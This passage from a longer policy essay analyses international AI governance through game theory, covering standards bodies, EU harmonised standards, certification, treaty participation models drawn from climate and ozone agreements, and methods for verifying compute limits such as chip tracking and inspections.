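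No common rules emerged for radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, because power was unevenly distributed among countries and they disagreed on basic principles. Countries did agree on rules for radio frequencies, since transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other and no country could solve that problem alone. Those rules changed as the balance of power changed.

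A small change to the table shows how a country can have power without making a threat. Suppose American companies have so many customers at home that the US format is worth 2.5 to the United States even if China doesn't use it. Adopting China's format is worth only 2, so the United States keeps its own format whatever China does. China then gets 2 if it adopts the US format and 0 if it doesn't, so it adopts the US format. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, recalls that Jack Knight used this kind of game to argue that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

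But China also has a large home market. If each country gets a value of 2.5 from its own format even as the only user, both keep their own, and the world has two standards. Neither would gain by switching, so a mediator could offer little except side payments. This outcome seems to me more likely for any AI standard that both governments care about and that works well enough inside one country.

A country can also win by moving first, because once enough products use its format, the best reply for every other country is to match it. This gives governments a reason to send experts to standards committees early. Cihon noted in 2019 that the American and Chinese governments had both made international AI standards a priority, and expected standard-setting to become more contentious, as it had in telecommunications.

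### When a standard mostly protects others

Now suppose the standard requires developers to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A country that follows it takes a loss of 2 from delay and expense. The protection is worth 1 to that country's own people and 3 to the other country.

| | China follows the standard | China ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| United States follows the standard | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
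| United States ignores it | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Some standards create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by ignoring the standard whatever the other does. Publishing the standard doesn't change those incentives. Cihon compares such standards to limits on pollution and calls them enforced standards, because someone has to make compliance worthwhile.

A third market can give two rival countries a reason to follow the same standard. If the EU admits AI products only from countries that follow the standard, and access to the EU adds more than 1 to each country's payoff, each country does better by following it whatever its rival does. A government that buys only from compliant companies gives companies the same incentive.

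Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. With the same numbers, a company that skips the tests saves 2, gives up 1 of protection for itself, and exposes others to an expected loss of 3. If courts make it pay more than a third of that loss, it loses money overall by skipping the tests. An insurer that covers the company's liability has a reason to charge less if the company is certified, so skipping the tests can raise the company's costs before any accident happens. Neither liability nor insurance works well for the worst disasters, which could cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

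Trade between the two rivals gives them a weaker incentive to adopt the standard than a third market does. Suppose the trade is worth 2 to each, and a country that follows the standard refuses to trade with one that doesn't. If both follow it, each gets 4, and if neither does, each gets 2. If only one follows it, that country gets −1 and its rival gets 3. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt: neither would abandon the standard if the other kept to it, but neither would go first, because the first mover would also lose the trade and fall from 2 to −1.

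All these mechanisms apply to things that people buy and sell. Cihon warns that the further a standard is from market transactions, the harder it is to give anyone a reason to follow it, and that a safety standard for basic research is unlikely to develop unless AI researchers deliberately work on one. This is a serious gap, because a laboratory could lose control of a system it never meant to sell.

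### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most developed plan for using trade in this way. Countries certified by the proposed International AI Organisation would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country, and would refuse to export specialised chips, models and other inputs to such countries.

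Imposing these restrictions is itself a condition of the certificate, so a government that fails to punish a rule-breaker risks losing its own. Normally, a government that punishes a rule-breaker loses some trade, so each would rather leave it to the others. Under this scheme, enforcement happens by default, and governments that want to avoid it have to organise.

In aviation, the American regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and it can ban a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. China accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. The two rivals therefore rely on the same set of safety standards.

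Import bans work less well for AI than for aviation. A country that bans an unsafe airline protects itself by keeping the airline's planes out of its airspace. A ban on AI imports gives much less protection, because someone abroad could still use a dangerous model to design a pathogen or attack the country's networks, so the ban is useful mainly as a penalty. It is also harder to enforce, since customs officers can't stop a copied file. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software.

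National regulators would deal with their own companies, so fewer foreigners would see a laboratory's secrets than under an inspectorate like the IAEA. But the scheme covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in private companies, and think military agreements would take longer. A government determined to race could still move its most dangerous work into a state project, which the certificate would not cover.

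### ISO, IEC and the management of AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987. National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, send experts to draft its AI standards and then vote on them. A final draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so no single country can veto it.

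Cihon argued in 2019 for using existing standards bodies instead of waiting for a new institution. These bodies could spread good practice, and a developer that publicly committed to a standard would give its rivals some evidence of its practices without publishing its research. Common standards would also make AI cheaper to develop and sell. Cihon acknowledged that this could speed up a race to develop AI, but hoped that safety standards and greater trust would offset the effect.

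The best-known result is ISO/IEC 42001, which the two organisations published in December 2023. Under the standard, an organisation should adopt a policy for managing its AI work, make particular people responsible, assess risks, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation does these things. The standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so a company trying to build superintelligence could, in principle, be certified.

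Cihon found in 2019 that international work on AI standards dealt mostly with market efficiency and ethics, and *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats this judgement. It also notes that people who agree that the most advanced AI needs safety standards often do not make clear what kind they mean.

### European standards

In the EU, a voluntary standard can gain legal force. If a company follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. A company may comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its way is good enough, so most companies would rather follow the standard.

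According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI systems. Both bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline in August. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

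The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). The others were still in development. The Commission had not even requested a standard for general-purpose models, which include the most capable ones. It points their developers to a code of practice, but following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance.

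Once these standards exist, they may well spread beyond Europe. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which led Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to change their privacy policies and influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. Those companies wanted European customers, and it was simpler to change their policies everywhere than only in Europe. But an AI laboratory could more easily keep separate safety practices for the models it sells in Europe and those it uses only in-house.

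### Protocols for AI agents

Standards for AI agents show the difference between the two games most clearly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets them exchange messages and hand over tasks in a common format. Connecting 20 agents to 50 tools could take 1,000 connectors without a shared protocol. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one, or 70 in all. The saving grows with every new user, so developers have a reason to adopt the protocol without being told to. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) lists both protocols among the things making agents easier to deploy.

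Mohanty also wants government AI safety institutes to take the lead on technical standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions to someone responsible. Companies have less incentive to adopt these standards, because a company whose agents carry a reliable identity is easier to blame when something goes wrong, while most of the benefit goes to the people its agents deal with. Mohanty therefore proposes voluntary commitments backed by independent certification.

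The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, covers AI agents in *AI Standards for Global Impact*. According to the paper, protocols such as MCP and A2A help with security and error management but need guidance from institutions and policymakers. Organisations probably could not register every agent as they do other AI systems, because there will soon be too many. The paper recommends that the platforms that run agents instead record each one's owner, creation date, data sources and degree of autonomy, though no platform has to do so.

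One way around the problem is to build the safety requirement into the protocol. If agents had to prove their identity before using any tool on the network, a developer who skipped that step would have an agent that couldn't use any of them. Wi-Fi set a precedent in 2006, when the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi devices began requiring new ones to support stronger encryption. But a protocol's owners want it to spread, and a burdensome requirement could drive developers to a rival protocol. An agent can also be unsafe even when its owner is known.

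### Do certificates change behaviour?

There is good evidence that companies will pay for certificates. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single site could cost over $100,000. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 in 159 countries. Cihon notes that cloud providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China, had widely adopted ISO's data security standards. These companies adopted the same standards despite the rivalry between their countries.

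These figures don't quite fit the theory. Cihon classifies the security standard as a network standard and the environmental one as an enforced standard, yet the environmental one had about nine times as many certifications. A good reputation with regulators was apparently enough incentive for many companies to get certified.

It is harder to show that a certificate changes what a company does, because the companies that apply may be the ones that already behave well. Cihon credits ISO 14001 with spreading better practices to middling companies, but adds that it has clearly not solved the larger environmental problems. There is even less evidence for AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) draws on research from other industries to identify two common failures: an organisation displays the certificate without doing what it stands for, or it meets every requirement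 but the programme still misses its goal.

ISO/IEC 42001 is open to both failures, since a company can pass an audit of its procedures even if its model is dangerous. Regular outside audits reduce the first failure. The rules against money laundering offer a partial answer to the second. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets those rules, assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. This would require tests that can reliably tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which nobody yet knows how to do.

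Trade penalties seem to help treaties work. Trager and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. However, governments may accept such penalties mainly where they already intend to comply.

### Slow committees and large companies

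European standards take six years to develop on average, and the Commission wants to cut this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even on a four-year schedule, work on a standard finished in December 2026 would have started in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The Commission also proposes firmer deadlines and a clearer role for its own fallback specifications when a standard isn't ready.

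Cihon and colleagues suggest basing certification on criteria that stay relevant for longer, such as how a company trains its developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. This helps certification keep up with AI, but the longer-lasting criteria are also the easiest to satisfy on paper.

The other complaint is that large companies write the rules. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that deciding what counts as a biased or fair system is a political choice, and objects that industry is making it behind closed doors. By the group's count, 78 of the 143 members of the European AI standards committee represented companies or consultancies (Kroet, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, 2025). The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency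 is a principle of world trade rules and of a code of conduct that binds every participant.

After that reply, the group complained to the European Ombudsman that the committee's membership and minutes were not public. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, which led it to ask the Commission to make the process more transparent. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request on 27 November.

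Keeping companies out of standards work would mean losing what they know. In 2019 Cihon warned that AI standards might fail to spread a culture of responsible deployment, and noted that the leading AI research organisations that shared this concern were not taking part in standards work. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and paper. Its members sit in separate economic, social and environmental chambers with equal voting power, so companies can contribute their knowledge without outvoting everyone else.

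## How many countries join, and what brings them in

A country that slows its AI development to reduce the risk of a catastrophe also protects the countries that keep going. Each government would therefore prefer to carry on while the others hold back, which economists call free riding. No state has to sign a treaty, so one with many members must make joining worth more than staying out.

### Barrett's coalition model

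The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simple version. A country that restrains itself loses c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. Since c is larger than b, no country restrains itself alone. If k countries restrain themselves, each of them gets kb − c and every other country gets kb.

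Countries first decide whether to sign. The k signatories then choose together, and they restrain themselves only if kb is at least c. The stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition.

Suppose there are 20 countries, with c = 10 and b = 3. Three signatories would not act, because each would get 9 − 10 = −1, but four would, because each would get 12 − 10 = 2. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting, and the country that left would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth country would get 5 by joining, but it gets 12 by staying out. The result is four members with 2 each and sixteen outsiders with 12 each, although all twenty would get 50 each if everyone joined. Signing is itself a game of chicken, because each country wants to be one of the sixteen outsiders.

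The twenty countries could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating if anyone leaves, a strategy called grim trigger. This would work if countries believed the threat. But after one departure, the other 19 would get 47 each by continuing to cooperate and nothing by stopping, so they would continue. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the countries that must carry it out would not prefer to renegotiate. In his repeated version of the game, this means at most 1 + c/b countries can sustain full cooperation, which is again four.

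Higher stakes make the coalition smaller. If b were as low as 0.52, restraint would leave countries better off only if all 20 joined. All 20 would join, and each would gain 0.4. Barrett concludes that treaties can sustain worldwide cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

Real treaties are often larger than this. Bård Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. One explanation is that many of these treaties require little. Harstad offers another, for treaties that limit emissions but not investment in clean technology. If a country stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it to join. They then invest less, because a country with more clean technology will have to accept deeper cuts in the next round of talks. The prospect of losing that investment discourages free riding. Karp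 and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, trace the small coalitions to the particular cost functions that economists had used, and find that a stable coalition can be arbitrarily large under other cost functions. The figure of four is therefore only illustrative, though countries do have an incentive to stay out.

### Two leading powers

With only two countries, the same model is much more hopeful. Let c = 10 and b = 6:

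| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| United States races | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma without a treaty, but with one, the stable coalition includes both countries because 2 × 6 is more than 10. If the United States refuses to sign, China will not pace alone, so the United States gets 0 instead of 2.

The threat to punish is also credible. Under Barrett's rule, a country that has cheated must pace alone for one round while the other races. The wronged country gets 6 from that round, rather than the 2 it would get by forgiving the cheat at once. With three countries and the same numbers, forgiving would be worth 8, so the threat would no longer be credible.

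In this model, any two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can form a stable coalition, so the result is not evidence about the United States and China in particular. The result also depends on three conditions.

The first is that each side can see whether the other has joined. Barrett assumes that all actions are public and that signatories keep their word. But a government that signed and then raced in secret would get a payoff of 6 until its rival found out.

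Each side must also react if the other leaves, before the lead becomes decisive. Suppose China lost only 5 by pacing, perhaps because it expected less from winning. China would then pace no matter what the United States did, so the United States would do better to race, with a payoff of 6 instead of 2. A government that announces it will pause unconditionally gives its rival less reason to join.

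The last condition is that no third country can catch up.

### More countries at the frontier

If a third country reaches the frontier with the same costs and benefits, the first two can still form a coalition. The newcomer gets 12 by racing and 8 by joining, so it stays out. A free rider on an AI treaty might overtake the members, whereas one on an ozone treaty does them limited harm. If this danger raises each member's cost from 10 to 13, two members get −1 each and the coalition collapses.

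All three may then join. The newcomer can no longer free-ride, because no coalition can survive without it. It must choose between a payoff of 8 in a full coalition and 0 in a race. But each country can now veto the coalition. If each frontier country is independently 90% likely to be willing to join, the chance that all are willing is 81% with two countries, 59% with five and 35% with ten.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or retrain, could increase the number of participants much faster. If these models reached the frontier, some of the groups able to build on them would be outside any signatory's control. An agreement that limited training but let members publish their most capable models would also help outsiders catch up. However, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) lists open weights among the reasons the winner of a race is unlikely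 to stay ahead, which weakens the case for racing.

### How the Montreal Protocol brought countries in

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators. Countries agreed to it in 1987, and every country had ratified it by 2009, according to the World Trade Organization's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*.

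The 1987 Montreal Protocol had a minimum-participation clause. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled. Such a clause protects the first countries to sign from being bound before enough others join, but it can't bring every country in on its own. If the 20 countries in the earlier example required all 20 to join and one refused, the other 19 would rewrite the clause rather than give up 47 each. A requirement that both the United States and China join an AI treaty would be more believable, since neither would slow down alone. A threshold of two thirds of the world's compute would probably be too low, because a country with the remaining third might still take the lead.

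The protocol also banned trade in the chemicals, and in products containing them, between parties and non-parties. In the 20-country example, an outsider that joins loses c − b = 7 from restraint, however many members there are. Suppose that trade between any two countries is worth 1 to each, and that members and outsiders may not trade. With four members, an outsider would gain four trading partners by joining and lose 15, so it stays out. With 14 members, it would gain 14 and lose five, a net gain of 9 that exceeds the loss of 7 from restraint, so all the remaining outsiders join. A minimum-participation clause set at 14 would let countries sign without risk before that point.

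A trade ban also hurts the members that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that they will. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the ozone treaty's trade ban was believable because it stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty. The threat worked without the parties having to carry it out. They also planned to ban goods made using ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, but dropped the idea as impracticable. An AI treaty would have the same difficulty, because customs officers can look for chips in a shipment but can't tell whether a forbidden model helped design the goods.

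Payments brought in poorer countries. In the example, a fifth member loses 7 by joining, but each of the four existing members gains 3. They could pay the new member 8 and still gain 4 between them. But every country would rather be paid than pay. The Montreal Protocol settled this with a fixed rule that gave extra time to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person. Since 1990, a Multilateral Fund has also covered developing countries' agreed extra costs. Richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007.

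Barrett attributes only part of the Montreal Protocol's success to its design. The ozone-depleting chemicals it covers cause deaths from skin cancer and were cheap to replace, so every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other did. The companies that made them were also the best placed to sell the substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute for the systems that an AI treaty would forbid.

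### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. It had a minimum-participation clause but no trade penalty for staying out. The United States did not join, while China and India did because the protocol required no cuts from them. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

A country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus another 30%. But it could insist on a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it, so it could in effect choose its own punishment. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* proposes that members pay into a common fund, which returns the money according to how much each cuts its emissions. A country that broke its promise would lose money it had already paid.

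Barrett argues that a treaty must attract countries, make them comply, and require them to change their behavior substantially. Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, for example, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms before they would ratify it.

The 2015 Paris Agreement prioritized participation. Nearly every country joined, and joining was easier because each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Even so, the United States has left twice, in 2020 and 2026. The AI agreements so far are closer to Paris than to Montreal, because they require little of the countries that sign. *Earth stewardship* describes William Nordhaus's alternative for climate, a club whose members give each other trade benefits that outsiders can't get.

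### Access to AI and compute

An AI treaty could offer its members access to AI technology. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security agreements and finds this kind of exchange in two. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry. In the 20-country example, every country would join if access were worth more than 7 to each member and closed to outsiders.

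The leading countries would have to give up some of their commercial advantage, and they would want a way to cut off a member that cheated. They could do this if members used the models through data centres that the leaders controlled, but not if members received the weights. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) leaves open whether sharing would slow the race, including under the Windfall Clause, a proposal to share extraordinary AI profits more widely.

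Cheaper compute for developers that follow the rules is another possible reward. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More performance raises a developer's chance of winning but may make its system harder to keep safe. Safety is proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ,

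and performance grows as performance compute to the power β. Doubling both kinds of compute therefore multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, making compute cheaper for everyone improves safety only if θ is below α/β, which is 1 in this case.

A large enough discount for one developer stops rivals from competing, so the favoured developer can spend freely on safety, but a moderate discount may only intensify the race. Giving the discount to the more careful developer doesn't always help, because its less careful rival may cut corners to keep up. These results come from numerical tests rather than proofs, and the one about discount size assumes that developers value winning but not performance for its own sake. Jensen and colleagues don't model discounts given in return for safety commitments,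 which they leave to future work. A rival state would also see a discount large enough to end competition as an attempt to win.

### Rewards and sanctions in a race

Evolutionary game theory can also be used to compare rewards with penalties. Players in these models tend to copy whoever has done better instead of calculating their best reply. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a race for a large prize, with rules like those of the race experiment described earlier. A careless team moves at speed s, compared with 1 for a careful team, but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything.

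Two careless teams do better than two careful ones only if (1 − p)s is above 1, which requires p to be below 0.33 when s = 1.5. But a careless team that meets a careful one can take the whole prize, so carelessness spreads whenever p is below 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, most teams end up careless even though they would be better off if all were careful.

Copying the rival's last move doesn't solve this, because the careless team gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead. People do it anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han reproduced the choices people made in their race experiment with a small set of strategies that respond to the rival.

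In Han and colleagues' model, careful teams can sanction careless ones by slowing them down, for instance by refusing to work with them, or reward other careful teams by sharing staff and knowledge to speed them up. Either action also slows the team that takes it. Sanctions generally reduce carelessness more than rewards do. A sanction strong enough to halt both teams favours the careful side whenever the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, however, effective sanctions suppress fast development that would have left the teams better off. Rewards don't have this side effect, so Han and colleagues recommend them when nobody knows the risk, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

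This warning about over-regulation depends on the model's assumption that only the careless team suffers the setback. If a disaster would hit everyone, carelessness is worth allowing in fewer cases.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes punishing only teams that break a pledge they chose to make. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that this greatly reduced carelessness in the middle range without suppressing useful speed in the lower range. Treaties are similar in that they bind only the states that join.

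*Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* uses a model of climate talks to suggest that the best policy is to reward cooperation while it is rare and switch to punishment once it is common. The paper also describes punishment as very hard to arrange in international agreements.

### What middle powers can do

Barrett's model treats all countries as identical, so it leaves out middle powers, meaning influential countries without a frontier AI programme to match those of the US or China. Middle powers can change what the US and China gain by racing, but they would achieve little by agreeing only to restrain themselves, because they aren't racing.

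Some middle powers control parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could make supplies conditional on joining a treaty, as large markets can do with access for certified products. Middle powers could also promise not to become the third racer, which would help meet one of the conditions for a stable pair, or they could host inspectors or data centres, as Canada and Mongolia might under Plan A.

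The European Union has made the United States back down before. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The EU then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to start. Barrett thinks the threat worked because the rules allowed the injured party to retaliate and gave it a reason to.

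An AI treaty would have no such rules for states that refused to join, and a government that expected a decisive advantage would accept far greater losses than it would for steel. Barrett warns that more severe penalties are less credible, and that countries may see them as illegitimate and start a trade war. Middle powers that depend on the United States for defence, or on China for trade, would be taking a serious risk. Their influence is probably greatest when both leaders already want an agreement and need help sustaining it.

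### Cooperation without visible damage

*Why AGI is not like climate change* objects that environmental treaties had advantages that an AI treaty won't have. Overfishing depletes the fish, so the reward for cheating shrinks. Countries also make many small decisions, can punish cheats in later rounds, and can all see the damage. By contrast, an AI lead may grow with use, the race may have only one decisive round, and a rival can't see a laboratory's failures from outside. The post concludes that overfishing and climate change turn from prisoner's dilemmas into stag hunts over time, while the AI race may remain a prisoner's dilemma.

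This is a good reason not to wait for the AI race to resolve itself, but it makes environmental cooperation sound easier than it has been. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. By 2004 emissions had risen by 32%, despite repeated negotiations and accumulating damage. The Montreal Protocol did better under the same conditions, which suggests that low costs, trade penalties and payments explain much of its success.

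According to the post, the game would still move towards a stag hunt if both governments came to see the risk of losing control as high. That could happen without visible damage to the world, but the evidence would have to come from experiments in which powerful models fail in ways their developers did not intend. Governments would need to share those results, even though each has a reason to hide its own failures.

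## How verification sustains an agreement, and for how long

In Barrett's model, a coalition of two holds together because each side can see whether the other has left. Real governments would need verification, meaning inspections, records and measurements that let each party check on the others. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice president, whether the United States would consider pausing if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the exchange and describes the problem as hard but solvable.

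Each side most fears a breakout by the other. Detection is useful only within the response window, the period in which a country can still answer a breakout before the cheater gains a lasting advantage.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three jobs: watching the chips in known data centres, making sure every new chip goes to one of these centres, and finding hidden chips.

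New chips are the easiest to track, because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could track each chip until it is installed in a declared data centre, and governments could halt any production that the inspectors couldn't track.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch's catalogue of very large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it was not meant to include smaller sites.

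Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In electricity records, a steady 10-megawatt load stands out from offices and shops, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

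A site small enough to avoid detection by satellite could still break a strict limit. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them do about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and could repeat GPT-4's training run in two months. The 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site with 1,000 H100s could reach in a month.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They know only what public research can detect, and intelligence agencies may detect more. Several small sites could also train one model together over a network. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore trust chip tracking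 more than searches for secret data centres.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre that serves customers can also train a forbidden model, so inspectors need to know how its operator uses the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check. Three use technology (security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power), and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies). The table lists the main methods for finding chips and checking their use.

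| Method | What it detects | What it can miss | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites | In use |
| Chip counts by inspectors | Chips missing from a declared site | Chips that nobody declared | Possible now, with access |
| Power measurements | More chip use than the operator declared | Forbidden training disguised as permitted work | In development |
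| Training records, partly rerun | False descriptions of a job | Jobs left out of the records | Pilot projects |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared job | Disguised traffic, if the analysis is weak | Pilot projects |
| Security features in chips | A chip's location and activity | Tampering, and chips without the features | Needs more research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know and will report | Small, loyal teams | Possible now |

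Training records are useful only if they cover nearly all of a site's computing. The operator lists what each chip did, and inspectors choose some of the jobs, rerun parts of them and check that the results match. They also compare power readings with the list to look for undeclared work. A site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, so an operator who could hide 10% of the site's activity would need only about a month, and one who could hide 1% would need about ten months.

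The rerunning has to happen somewhere both countries trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) describes a workable scheme that needs special verification hardware in data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for the checks. Inspectors have to be sure the operator hasn't rigged that centre, and the operator has to be sure it won't leak the model.

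Scher and Thiergart also suggest a simpler method, limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send answers to users but too slow for the constant data exchange a large training run requires. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, while most other methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. There has been some progress since. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported on a small group of engineers building verification technology. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo says it is building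 a pilot system that reruns jobs and taps the network on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its verification equipment and publish the results, including the failures. But these tests involve racks of servers, and a treaty would have to cover data centres with tens of thousands of chips.

A pause that began today would therefore be crude. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that it would mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. An idle data centre is much easier to check than a busy one. Better tools would let data centres run again for permitted work, so signatories would give up less by joining an agreement.

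Watching chips is also not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on the research itself, some aimed at covert projects. Checking research is harder than counting chips because a few people can work out a better training method without building anything a satellite could see.

### What inspectors achieved in arms control

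Rivals can accept intrusive inspections, as the United States and Russia did under the START I treaty. Wasil and colleagues describe how each country's inspectors could visit suspect sites in the other at short notice. Inspectors also stayed at certain missile factories round the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and a joint commission settled disputes. Inspectors at a data centre would have to search many more vehicles, because a server with eight chips fits in a van.

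Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could inspect the other to confirm it. The inspection requirement still had some value, because a government that turns inspectors away warns its rival before anyone has proved a violation.

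The IAEA has a more mixed record. An Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. After the 2015 nuclear deal, they confirmed that Iran was complying, and it continued to comply for a time after the United States left in 2018. The inspectors did their job, but they couldn't keep the United States in the deal or stop Iran from reducing its compliance as American sanctions increased.

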